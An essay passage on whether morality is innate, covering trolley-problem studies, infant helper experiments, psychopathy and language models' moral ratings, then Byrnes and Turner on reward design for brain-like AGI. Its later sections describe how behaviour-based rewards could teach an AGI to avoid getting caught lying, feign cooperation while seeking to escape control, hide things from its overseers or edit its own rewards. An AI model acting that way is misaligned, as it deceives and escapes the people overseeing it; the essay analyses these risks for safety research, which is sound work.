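1. They work out what the bystander would cause, and in what order.
2. They mark each effect as good or bad.
3. They sort the effects into his end, his means and his side effects.
4. They look for acts that are wrong unless something excuses them, such as battery, which is touching someone harmfully without consent.
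5. They apply a version of the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a harm that is a side effect of doing greater good, but not a harm that is the means of doing it.

Pushing the man is battery, and his body stops the trolley, so the harm is the means of stopping it. The person on the side track is also hit without consenting, but the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the harm in that case is a side effect.

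Two further stories from the same survey test this more directly, because both involve a switch rather than a push. In both, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still reach the five people unless something on the loop stops it. When a heavy man would stop it, 56 per cent approved of throwing the switch. Approval rose to 72 per cent when a heavy object would stop it and a man happened to be standing in front of the object. So people seem to care whether a harm is a means or a side effect. But approval differed by only 16 percentage points here, compared with 73 between the original switch and the push. Something else about pushing, perhaps the physical contact, must also matter a great deal.

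### The argument from thin moral evidence

The moral poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fits the schema that Dupre uses for grammar:

1. Children come to judge acts partly by whether a harm is a means or a side effect.
2. They learn from praise and blame for particular acts, and hardly anyone tells them the principle.
3. They have general learning mechanisms, which can pick up, for example, which acts get them into trouble.
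4. Those mechanisms could not arrive at the principle from that evidence, because nothing visible in an act marks a harm as a means.
5. Whatever makes up the shortfall is specific to morality.

Dwyer instead points out that young children tend to think hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but that eating with one's fingers is wrong only where there is a rule against it. Adults scold them for both, so it isn't obvious how they learn the difference.

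The second step is weaker for morality than for grammar. Parents seldom correct a child's grammar, but they often correct her conduct and explain why, with remarks like "You hurt her" or "He didn't do it on purpose". If they also react differently to hitting and to bad table manners, the children in Dwyer's argument have a clue that the two kinds of rule differ. The nativist can fairly answer that these corrections mostly concern simple cases, such as snatched toys. Few parents ever explain that a harm that would be tolerable as a side effect is intolerable as a means.

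The fifth step has a more serious problem. "Clause" and "subject" seem useful only for grammar, but a child needs the notions of an end and a means to understand almost anything people do. When her father stands on a chair to reach a shelf, she has to see that reaching the shelf is his goal. If she already has these notions, she needs to learn only that they matter for blame, and the notions she starts with needn't be specifically moral.

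### Learning a rule from a few violations

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have tried to show how a general learner could acquire such distinctions. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), they focus on the difference between doing something and allowing it to happen. Most everyday rules apply only to doing. For example, a person violates the rule against breaking promises when she breaks her own promise, but not when she fails to stop someone else from breaking theirs.

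Nichols and his colleagues showed people examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and then asked about new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016) reports that people who had seen only violations in which somebody caused an outcome extended the rule to other ways of causing things, but not to failing to prevent the outcome. The researchers explain this by the same reasoning that favours a narrow grammar over a wide one. If the rule also forbade allowing the outcome, some of the examples should have shown somebody allowing it.

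Ayars and Nichols (2017) found in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants needed only one example of somebody causing the outcome to conclude that the rule was about acts. The statistical explanation has trouble accounting for this. If half of the possible violations of the wider rule were failures to prevent the outcome, one example of somebody causing it would only double the odds in favour of the narrow rule, so the participants must already have favoured that rule.

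A nativist would say that people are born inclined to assume a new rule is about acts. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn to assume this. Most of the rules they have met were about acts, so they form an *overhypothesis*, a general expectation about what rules are like, and apply it to each new one. Three studies of how people form such expectations support this account. It is a good answer, but it leaves open how a child learns her first few rules, when she has no earlier ones to generalise from.

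Similar reasoning can explain how people decide whom a rule applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) propose that people infer a rule's social scope from the evidence they have, as good statistics would recommend. If the evidence fits a rule for one group only, such a learner will adopt that narrow rule. They tested this idea, in research that included a study of 480 adults, as an alternative to the view that children are innately tribal and expect each group to have its own rules, which psychologists have often assumed. They conclude that a deep-rooted tribal bias isn't necessary to explain why people so readily acquire narrow rules, though they don't claim to have shown that nobody has one.

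Nativists object that the rules in these experiments are far simpler than the morality children acquire. In that morality, whether an act was wrong can depend on self-defence, provocation, honest mistakes, carelessness and sometimes a duty to rescue. They also say they have only ever claimed that general learning is an unlikely explanation, not an impossible one. Both points are fair, and the experiments also start with learners who can already tell doing from allowing, just as the Bayesian learner of grammar starts with hypotheses somebody has supplied.

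If morality has an innate grammar, some rules should be hard or impossible to learn, as impossible languages are supposed to be. One candidate is a rule that forbids people to let something happen but permits them to cause it deliberately. No society seems to have such a rule, though it combines only familiar ideas. Testing adults can't show whether children are born unable to learn it. Adults might find the rule hard because they have spent their lives with ordinary rules, or easy because they can reason in ways a three-year-old can't.

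### Whether there are any universal moral rules

Even if children *could* learn morality with general abilities, a moral rule found in every society might suggest that they don't have to. In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz argues that nobody has found such a rule. He counts a psychological trait as innate if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to it. This definition combines being unlearned with being specialised, which the language debate treats as separate properties, so when Prinz says a trait is not innate, he sometimes means only that it is not specifically moral.

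He describes three ways in which morality could be innate, each named after an animal. It could be rigid, like the behaviour of insects. It could have a few settings, like the blue-headed wrasse, a fish whose largest female turns male when the group's male dies. Or it could be open-ended but still depend on a dedicated learning system, like the starling, which can copy many birds' songs using an ability that evolved for song. The alternative is that morality resembles a trick that people get an animal to perform. Skinner conditioned a pigeon to play a toy piano, which it did through general learning. Circus fleas toss a ball because the trainer has coated it with a chemical they dislike, so they use a specialised instinct for something it didn't evolve to do.

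The most plausible universal moral rule is a ban on harming the innocent. Prinz offers the Ilongot of Luzon as a counterexample. Among them, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from another village, and the women cheered him when he came home. In parts of highland New Guinea, homicide has accounted for 20 to 35 per cent of recorded male deaths. Most societies do forbid some harm, but he thinks this can be explained without an innate rule, because a society that let people kill their neighbours at will would fall apart and people usually gain nothing by hurting others.

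The nativist can defend a weaker rule, that harm is wrong unless there is an overriding reason for it. Prinz calls this rule empty because one could replace "harm" with any verb and get a true rule. But the rule does seem to distinguish harm from other acts, since people in most societies feel they need a reason to hit someone but not to whistle. A moral grammar could also allow communities to differ over whom they may harm, as universal grammar allows them to differ over word order. Chomsky's theory, however, was useful because it listed a few possible settings. If the list of acceptable reasons for harm is as long and miscellaneous as Prinz says, the moral version predicts very little.

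Prinz accepts that people are born sociable, that they find other people's distress unpleasant, and that they are probably disposed to care about one another. He denies only that these dispositions amount to morality, since "make friends" is not a moral rule. His opponents would call some of the same dispositions the beginnings of a moral sense.

### What babies prefer

The best-known evidence for such beginnings is an experiment that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third pushed it down. When an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies showed no such preference when the shape on the hill had no eyes and never moved by itself, so they did not simply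 like things that push upwards.

In one replication by Hamlin and a colleague, 23 of 32 infants showed the same result, but other laboratories did not reproduce it. In 2012, Damian Scarf and his colleagues pointed out that the climber in the original study had bounced up and down on reaching the top, and argued that the babies might just have liked the bouncing.

ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then organised a much larger test, which Hamlin helped to lead. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results from 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months and got usable data from 567. When the climber had eyes, 49 per cent of the babies chose the helper. When the object on the hill was inanimate, 56 per cent chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance.

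If about half of the 567 saw the version with a living climber, the margin of error is around six percentage points either way. The true preference in this experiment is therefore very unlikely to be near the 93 per cent found in 2007, or even the 72 per cent found in the more modest replication. The paper concludes that the effect in the hill experiment is weaker than researchers had estimated, absent, or slower to develop.

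The developmental psychologist Michael Frank warns in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) against concluding that the original finding was false. All 37 laboratories showed the same videos, so the project tested only one set of stimuli, and those videos may have been too fast. But he acknowledges that this is little comfort, since experts had tried to design videos that would produce the effect. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* asks whether the result supports Locke's blank slate and answers "perhaps", which is about right for this one experiment. Even if babies don't prefer helpers at ten months, the preference might still mature later.

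Newer studies have found positive results with other methods. In a study of 90 newborns, according to Pediatric Oncall's *Newborns Prefer Kindness Over Hostility* (2025), Alessandra Geraci, Hamlin and two colleagues showed five-day-old babies pairs of looping videos and timed how long they looked at each. The babies looked longer when one figure approached or helped another than when it avoided or hindered it, but they showed no preference between videos without social interaction. Hamlin argues in UBC's *Kindness counts* that they could hardly have learned this, because newborns sleep a great deal and can't see far. But BPS Research Digest's *Newborns may have innate sense of prosocial behaviour* (2025) points out that the babies spent less time looking at the non-social videos overall. They may have shown no preference there because those videos bored them.

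It is also unclear what a preference for helpers would mean. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, the infants looked more at helpers but had trouble evaluating characters who behaved inconsistently. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* offers an interpretation in which a baby who sees one figure help another infers that the two are close, rather than judging anyone's character. That would be an impressive social ability, but it wouldn't require the baby to approve of anything.

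Even if newborns do like to watch one figure help another, this would be evidence only of an innate attraction. Unlike a moral grammar, an attraction doesn't distinguish means from side effects, and the brainstem might be able to produce it from simple cues of movement. Moral nativists often cite such findings as support for a moral grammar, but the findings would fit just as well with Prinz's view that people are born sociable and learn the rules.

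### Knowing, judging and caring

The analogy with language conflates three parts of a normal moral sense. A person with a normal moral sense knows which acts the people around her judge wrong. She has rules, mostly unconscious, that let her judge cases she has never encountered. She also cares about right and wrong, in that an act's wrongness makes her somewhat reluctant to do it, and she feels guilty if she does.

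An anthropologist who lives among people with elaborate food taboos can learn a list of forbidden dishes in her first month. After a year she can predict how her hosts will judge a dish that none of them has tasted, so she has presumably learned something like their rules. But she needn't feel any guilt if she eats a dish they would forbid, alone.

Grammar has counterparts for only the first two. Knowing which sentences people accept differs from having the rules that produce new ones, but a fluent speaker can break a rule for a joke without going against anything she cares about.

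Some theories of morality deny that caring is a separate matter. Prinz holds that moral judgements rest on emotions, so that judging an act wrong means being disposed to feel guilt at doing it and anger at others who do. On this view, the anthropologist knows what her hosts condemn but makes no moral judgement of her own. In *Rational Rules*, Nichols explains how people acquire rules by general-purpose statistical learning, and also proposes that representing a rule brings some motivation to follow it. If he is right, a child who learns a rule also starts to care about following it. That may well be true of people, but it would be a fact about how human learning connects to human motivation, and something innate could be responsible for the connection.

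### Psychopaths and moral knowledge

People with psychopathy seem to show that someone can know an act is wrong without caring. They lie, manipulate and hurt others with little remorse. But an early and influential study by James Blair in 1995 suggested that they also fail to understand that these acts are wrong. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his finding that psychopathic patients in psychiatric hospitals had difficulty telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention, a distinction made by the young children Dwyer describes. Prinz cites the study as evidence that people without the usual emotions can't make moral judgements.

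In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reported a different result. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. All three groups judged harms requiring physical contact less permissible than harms at a distance, and the psychopaths' judgements followed the same pattern as the other groups'. Their paper's title says that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

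*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separates judgement from choice even more clearly. People answered questions about whether it was acceptable to sacrifice somebody and whether they would do it themselves. Those with stronger psychopathic traits gave much the same answers as others to the first question, but were more likely to say they would do it. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements.

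The separation isn't complete, however. Other studies have found that psychopathic people are more likely to approve of sacrificing one person for many, and *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* describes conflicting results about which kind of psychopathy is responsible. Dilemmas may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which a person can apply by reasoning about words. When the researchers asked separately about frightening people, psychopathy did affect the answers. This suggests that someone who hardly feels fear may not fully understand what is bad about causing it.

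When psychopaths make moral judgments, they may be reporting other people's standards rather than their own. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from other people in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

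Psychopathic people therefore aren't examples of perfect moral knowledge with no concern at all. But they know only slightly less about morality than other people do and often treat others far worse, so the missing knowledge is unlikely to explain all of their behaviour. This doesn't show that normal concern is innate, because people could in principle acquire it through learning that goes wrong in psychopaths.

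### Moral judgement in language models

Language models provide evidence about what a learner can know about morality without a human upbringing. In 2023, Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together. Many of the scenarios came from published studies, so some may have been in the model's training data, but memorisation could hardly explain all of the model's agreement with people in everyday use.

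A language model can give the same moral verdicts as people without having the same rules. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models prefer inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do, and that most of the models they tested also leaned towards answering "no". A model with that leaning can reverse its advice when someone rewords the question so that "no" means acting, though a person's moral rules aren't supposed to depend on the grammar of the question. The researchers traced these biases to the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the biases need not come from the moral content of the text it learned from.

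As with grammar, the models' success shows only that *some* learner can acquire the knowledge without innate rules for it. Their training text includes a lot of explicit moral argument and discussion of trolley problems. To challenge the claim about children, someone would have to train a network on roughly what a child hears and sees, then test it on cases of self-defence and honest mistakes.

None of this shows whether a model cares about others. A model that rates cruelty as very wrong has predicted what people would say, and an anthropologist could do the same without sharing their values. A model's developers can train it to behave well, but they need evidence other than the model's ratings to tell whether they have succeeded.

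### What moral nativism would lose

If linguists concluded that children need no innate grammar, moral nativists would lose the theory on which they modeled their own. Hauser and Mikhail took from Chomsky the idea of a faculty with its own principles, the comparison of differences between communities to settings that each one chooses, and the form of their main argument. Moral nativists would also lose a precedent, since the moral faculty would then have to be the first of its kind.

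The loss would be greater for moral rules than for knowledge of physics. By Chater and Christiansen's distinction, learning what one's community condemns mostly means matching other people, as learning a language does. Rules that children found hard to learn would also tend to change or disappear as each generation passed them on. So if general learning is enough for grammar, we can reasonably expect it to be enough for learning which acts people judge wrong, and probably for learning the rules behind those judgements.

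But the moral nativist's argument doesn't logically depend on the linguistic one. Children might hear enough speech to work out the clause rule for reflexives and still not get enough evidence to tell a means from a side effect. Likewise, even if Chomsky were entirely right about language, that would do little to answer the objection that children use the notions of ends and means for everything.

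If nativists lost the debate over language, the case for innate emotions and drives would be almost unaffected. The evidence for them never came from grammar, and opponents of a moral faculty accept many of them, as Prinz does with sociability and distress at other people's pain. Language, too, combines rules that a child learns with what Carruthers considers an innate drive to communicate. A child could use one general learning mechanism to learn every rule of her language and of her community's morality, while her interest in other people still came from something innate.

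## Built-in drives and learned values in a brain-like AGI

Nativists and empiricists disagree about what must be innate for a child to learn a language, but they agree that the sentences she hears determine which language she learns. Values don't work like this, since someone can learn facts without coming to want anything in particular, as the anthropologist did when she learned her hosts' food taboos.

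*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a program like AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing them, learning Reversi. With a reward of +1 for winning and –1 for losing, it gets better and better at winning. If its programmers swap the two numbers, it gets better and better at losing. The rules of Reversi are the same in both cases and don't determine which result the program aims for.

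In Byrnes's account of the brain, what a person wants depends on rewards from the Steering Subsystem, so the fifth premise could be false even if the other four were true.

The contrast between language and values is less sharp for a learner that imitates. A language model trained on polite text writes politely, so its training text gives it something like a standard of conduct. Children imitate too, and they might absorb some of their values from the people around them in the same way. Byrnes thinks people take up the tastes of those they admire because it feels good to have their approval, or even to imagine it. On this view, an innate reward drives much of the imitation. If he is wrong about that, learning values is more like learning a language than he thinks.

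### Why genes can't simply specify what to value

Even if motivation is innate, there may be limits on what genes can make people care about. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly specify most human values. He starts with an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. She expects the AI to learn roughly the human concept of a tree, so she considers writing a goal that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are. But she has to write the goal before training, when the AI has no such concept and she can't know which parts of the network will encode it.

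The same difficulty arises with the fear of death. A child learns what death is, and if her cortex starts out with random connections, the concept will form in different neurons than it did in her brother's brain. Genes therefore can't specify a connection between the "death" neurons and the circuits for fear. Turner concludes that people have no inherited circuits that detect when they are thinking about death, their family, cheating on a partner, or somebody's higher status. However, genes can build circuits that respond to the senses, because sensory signals enter the brain at predictable places. For example, a detector for cute faces could connect to the cells that carry signals from the eye and trigger a reward whenever it responded.

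The obstacle is that the concept of death has no fixed location in the brain, not that the genome has limited capacity. If it had one, the instruction to fear death might be very short.

Turner sets out three possibilities: genes can locate learned concepts in a way engineers could copy, they can do so in a way engineers couldn't copy, or they can't locate most of the concepts that matter. He favours the last. If he is right, this would be important to AI designers, because people do often care about one another, and evolution would have achieved this without solving the engineer's problem with trees.

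He first put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at 4 per cent, then raised it to 8, and finally lowered it to 3. He lowered it partly because of an old dispute about chicks. Konrad Lorenz thought they were born with a tendency to peck, but his critic Lehrman cited research that traced pecking to movements the chick makes before it hatches. This seems a weak reason to lower the estimate, because pecking that developed from movements inside the egg could still be innate by Dupre's definition, and a chick doesn't need a learned concept to peck.

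Concepts might still form in a predictable layout, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit connected to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss theirs, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. But the study of animals and artefacts that Laurence and Margolis cite found the same layout in blind and sighted people, so the layout is probably more predictable than Turner thinks. Byrnes accepts that most people's concept of death may be in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to the millimetre, but he thinks the particular neurons differ from person to person. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so a connection to roughly the right spot would reach many other concepts.

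### Picking out a concept by examples

One reader of Turner's post replied that genes don't need to specify where in the brain a concept is. They could encode a few compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, the neuron that responded most strongly to those pictures would be the one for trees, wherever it was, and the brain could connect it to a reward. The reader called this a dumb example of the more general method of describing a concept by a few conditions and accepting whatever fits them best. Death, for example, follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves its victims unable to affect anything. The fit doesn't have to be exact, since even people who believe in ghosts have a concept of death that roughly meets these conditions.

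Turner accepts that this is possible in principle but thinks it unlikely, because many indirect schemes sound plausible and few work. He adds that the conditions for death use other concepts that genes can't locate either. This answer is convincing for death, because a child has to learn what illness is, but less so for trees, which she can recognise by sight. Another critic of the method observed that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, whereas an innate fear should appear as soon as a child grasps the concept. Adults may fear death simply because it would prevent nearly everything else they want.

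The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the reader who proposed the tree pictures also expected genes to specify only a few things this way. Another reader suggested a simpler method for family. Genes could build a face detector and a store for the faces a child sees most in early childhood. An adopted child would then treat the people who raised her as family, as adopted children generally do. Turner agrees that genes could do this but says, correctly, that it wouldn't locate the concept "family" in what the child has learned. Still, the example shows that genes don't need to store pictures of family members if a child's surroundings supply them.

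### How an innate reaction attaches to a learned concept

Byrnes builds on a similar idea in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he published in 2024 and later turned into a preprint of the same name (2026). His simplest example is the fear of spiders, which he thinks develops in four steps:

1. A circuit in the brainstem responds to anything that looks roughly like a spider, judging by simple patterns of shape and movement. It makes mistakes in both directions. A centipede can set it off, and an odd-looking spider that keeps still may not.
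2. The brainstem makes the person tense and turns her eyes towards the spider. It also forces her attention onto what she sees, so that her cortex is occupied with the spider and not, in Byrnes's example, with a daydream about Taylor Swift.
3. A learning circuit that Byrnes calls a *short-term predictor*, probably in or near the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns which of them go with the brainstem's reaction. The person's concept of a spider is active at the time, so it becomes one of the signals that predict the reaction.
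4. The prediction can now cause the reaction without the detector. She tenses up when someone tells her there is a spider behind her, or when she thinks about spiderwebs or a certain corner of the basement, because these thoughts have a lot in common with the earlier ones.

No gene has to specify where the concept of a spider will form, because the predictor learns to find it. Real spiders serve as its examples, as the reader's tree pictures were meant to.

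The predictor also has to stop learning at the right times. In a simplified version of its learning rule, p is the reaction it predicts, s is the signal from the brainstem (1 for a spider, 0 for none), and η is the learning rate:

new p = p + η × (s − p)

If p starts at 0 and η is 0.5, three sightings raise the prediction to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If the person then thought about spiders three times with none in view (s = 0) and the predictor kept learning, p would fall to about 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11, and she would soon be calm about a spider she knew was behind her. Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that someone who feared only visible spiders could make herself feel better by closing her eyes. He proposes that the learning rate drops to zero when she isn't paying attention to what she sees, which would keep the prediction at 0.875.

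### From spiders to sympathy

Concern for other people could develop in a similar way. Byrnes thinks the brainstem has crude detectors for human faces, voices, touch and gait that all switch on a single signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) Merely thinking about someone can also switch it on, with the help of a short-term predictor.

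The brain then has to register how the other person feels. Each person's brain has predictors that have learned from that person's own experience which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure and displeasure. Suppose a man notices his friend Zoe, who looks miserable. Byrnes suggests that the flag turns his attention away from the state of his own body for a fraction of a second, so any pattern of feeling in his cortex at that moment comes from his idea of Zoe. The pattern for misery becomes active, and the predictor responds as it would to his own misery. Because the flag is on, the brainstem treats the response as information about Zoe.

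The brainstem turns this into a reward with the help of two more signals. One represents whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy, and the other how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. Leaving out the details, the result is roughly:

reward = stakes × friendship × how pleased Zoe seems

The same circuit produces both compassion and spite because friendship is a quantity that is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's misery is therefore unpleasant, while an enemy's is enjoyable.

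Byrnes thinks this circuit also makes people want to be liked. When Zoe looks the man in the eye, her face captures his attention while she is thinking about him, so he learns to want her to feel good about *him* in particular. Slight differences in what triggers the circuit could therefore lead to quite different people. Byrnes imagines a woman named Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. She would end up caring a lot about being liked, compared with how much she cared about other people's happiness.

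Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors, but he describes his circuits for particular social instincts as speculative and at best oversimplified. He can only guess where in the brain the flag is, and suggests looking for it by tracing where the face detector sends its signals. One study found that rats release trapped rats only when they feel friendly towards them, which fits a circuit for compassion, but Byrnes points out that a rat might simply find the sound of a happy squeak rewarding. The account has no working simulation, so it is not yet even a possibility proof, though it describes how genes could lead people to care about others without specifying where the concept of a person will form.

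A critical review posted under *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* makes a similar point against Turner. The circuits for fear and fighting are older than the cortex, and signals from the body connect newer areas to them, so just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates these older circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes can access abstract concepts in this way. The review and Turner's argument are compatible, because genes may be unable to attach fear to a concept directly but still build a system that reliably learns to do it.

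### Simple rewards or exact ones

Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope use the inaccessibility argument to support *shard theory*, the view that people's values grow out of simple innate rewards through experience. A shard is a learned tendency that becomes active in certain situations, and a person's values consist of many such tendencies. For example, a toddler who likes sweet things might learn to ask for biscuits in her grandmother's kitchen, and later come to value her grandmother's company for its own sake. Pope and Turner think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does, and they don't imagine them as little people inside the head.

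The theory borrows heavily from Byrnes's picture of the brain, but Byrnes objects to calling the innate rewards "crude". He guesses that describing the brain's reward function would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Both sides can therefore agree that learning supplies most of the detail. But as the Reversi example shows, a very small part of a system can determine what the rest works towards. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point" in making a brain-like AGI safe. Byrnes complains that researchers neglect this choice, and that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote only a few paragraphs to what the rewards should be.

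His notes also describe how two innate rewards might combine to produce a value that neither specifies. In the example, Bob enjoys the taste of wine and comes to admire people who talk about it enthusiastically. Because he wants the approval of people he admires, he starts to take pride in being a connoisseur. Bob wouldn't have reached this value by this route without both an innate liking for the taste and an innate reward for approval, even though no gene specifies connoisseurship.

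Shard theorists are right that the reward function doesn't fully determine a person's values. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. In both cases, values a person has already learned lead her to turn down a reward or to change what she will find rewarding. So the order of her experiences matters, since someone who tried the drug before learning to fear addiction might have ended up with different values.

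Byrnes treats this as a warning to designers, because it would be hard to predict what an AGI would want if it could edit its own reward function. But some writers on shard theory find it encouraging, because an AGI that acquired good values early might use the same ability to protect them.

### What the heritability of values shows

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that shard theory understates the role of genes. Studies of twins and other relatives have found that values are heritable, and the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. Miller would expect it to fall if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and people learned everything else from experience. Brain-imaging studies have also found genetic influences on every part of the brain, not just the parts that supply rewards.

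Heritability is the share of the variation in a group of people that comes from genetic differences between them:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

If people's scores on a test of authoritarian attitudes had a variance of 100, and genetic differences accounted for 50 of it, the heritability would be 50 per cent. Heritability doesn't show how genes affect a trait, or even how much they have to do with it. The number of fingers, for example, has a low heritability even though genes build hands, because most adults with fewer than ten fingers have lost some in accidents.

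Byrnes finds the twin studies convincing, and he isn't surprised that heritability rises with age. He imagines a girl whose innate reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. Nobody expresses such ideas in her sheltered childhood, so she doesn't hold them. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, and has come across authoritarian arguments that appeal to her. An identical twin living apart from her might grow more like her in this way, even if no gene specified authoritarianism. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward function would have this effect. He can also explain the imaging results, because he thinks the large-scale wiring of the cortex is innate.

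One proponent of shard theory guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that the theory is about *how* genes influence values and does not strongly predict how much. The theory is therefore compatible with Miller's evidence, but heritability is at most weak evidence for it.

Miller also objected that Turner's reasoning would rule out things genes already do. Genes build hearts, spines and retinas without access to a finished one, so it isn't clear why a fear of death should be any harder. But a heart grows in much the same way in everybody, whereas a fear of death has to connect to a concept that each person learns for herself. Miller replied that animals have plainly evolved to avoid what kills them, whatever the mechanism. Jumping spiders, for instance, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them.

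Turner doesn't dispute this, but he wonders whether anyone would notice the cases where evolution failed. He imagines frogs that learn to expect death from an undercurrent that their senses can't directly detect. Genes might have no way to make the frogs fear it, and a biologist who studied the frogs' many successful adaptations wouldn't know that this one was missing.

The heritability of values is good evidence that upbringing alone doesn't produce them. But a designer can't infer from it whether genes supply a few rewards or many detailed preferences, because either would make relatives resemble one another.

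### The unlabelled world-model

The builders of a brain-like AGI would face the same problem as the engineer with trees, but on a much larger scale. Byrnes imagines the AGI's knowledge as a huge number of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Programmers can't write a reward for acting ethically unless they can connect the word "ethically" to the right patterns.

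Telling the AGI to act ethically, the way people now instruct language models, wouldn't solve the problem, because the AGI could understand the instruction perfectly without caring about it.

Programmers could instead reward good behaviour when they saw it and punish lying. But they can only punish lies they notice, so in practice they would be punishing the AGI for *getting caught* lying. Byrnes calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on the AGI's visible behaviour and the state of the world. He argues that they will all eventually lead to an AGI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for a chance to escape control. That may be too strong, given his own example of the addictive drug. An AGI that had learned to value honesty early on might refuse to try the lies that would teach it that undetected lying pays off. Still, designers would be relying on it to learn honesty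 first, and Byrnes thinks it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

Human sympathy doesn't depend on getting caught, because it responds to thoughts. Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers to bring his spouse a bubble tea if he will destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. He would never meet them, and nobody would ever find out. He would refuse, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself. To give an AGI a reward of this kind, programmers would have to identify its concepts of human feelings, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers three ways to do it:

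- They could copy the brain, giving the AGI human-like emotions and a circuit like the one that registers Zoe's misery.
- They could let the AGI watch a great many videos of people, then search its network for the concepts of emotions it has formed and label them.
- They could write the concepts in by hand. Byrnes suspects that this is incoherent, because the hard part is how a concept relates to everything else the AGI knows, and the AGI has to learn that.

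Byrnes leans towards searching the network, but sees a dilemma in it. If the programmers keep showing the AGI new examples of good and bad conduct, it will eventually meet situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the labels on those examples no longer match what the programmers intended. If the programmers stop, the AGI's ideas will keep changing as it learns, and what it learned from the earlier examples may lose its original meaning. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and hasn't found a solution.

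### Why a loving family isn't enough

*Two paths forward*, a chapter of Byrnes's introductory series, warns that bringing up an AGI in a loving human family wouldn't be enough. What the AGI learned from the experience would depend on its drives. A child minds a scolding partly because disapproval hurts. An AGI with no reward for approval would learn from the same scolding only what makes its parents angry, which could also help it hide things from them.

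A designer who left out an innate bias for grammar could make up for it by training the AGI on more text. More time with a family wouldn't make up for a missing drive in the same way, because the AGI would get better at predicting the family but would have no more reason to share their concerns.

Human-like drives wouldn't guarantee human-like values either. People's social instincts have always developed in human bodies and cultures, and at human speed. An AGI would be in a very different situation, so Byrnes warns designers not to assume that the same drives would have the same results. For example, the crude detectors might lead an AGI to sympathize with teddy bears and spend resources on their welfare, or to feel no sympathy for people. Humans also differ in their sympathies, since some care about the feelings of flies and others don't.

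### Copying social instincts or setting other goals

Byrnes distinguishes two broad approaches to designing a brain-like AGI's motivation. To build a *controlled AGI*, designers decide what it should try to do, then choose its rewards and other features to bring that about. To build a *social-instinct AGI*, they give it drives like the ones behind human compassion and morality, and its values develop from those drives.

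Controlled AGI is attractive because its makers could decide its purpose in advance. But Byrnes has ideas for installing only some kinds of goal, such as those that are concrete, directly testable, or related to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a goal such as doing what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. He is currently much more pessimistic about the controlled approach, and his 2026 notes mostly explore social instincts.

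He doesn't recommend copying those instincts exactly. He would leave out the rewards that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights. He would keep what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes people want their friends to be happy, and Approval Reward, which makes people want their friends to think well of them.

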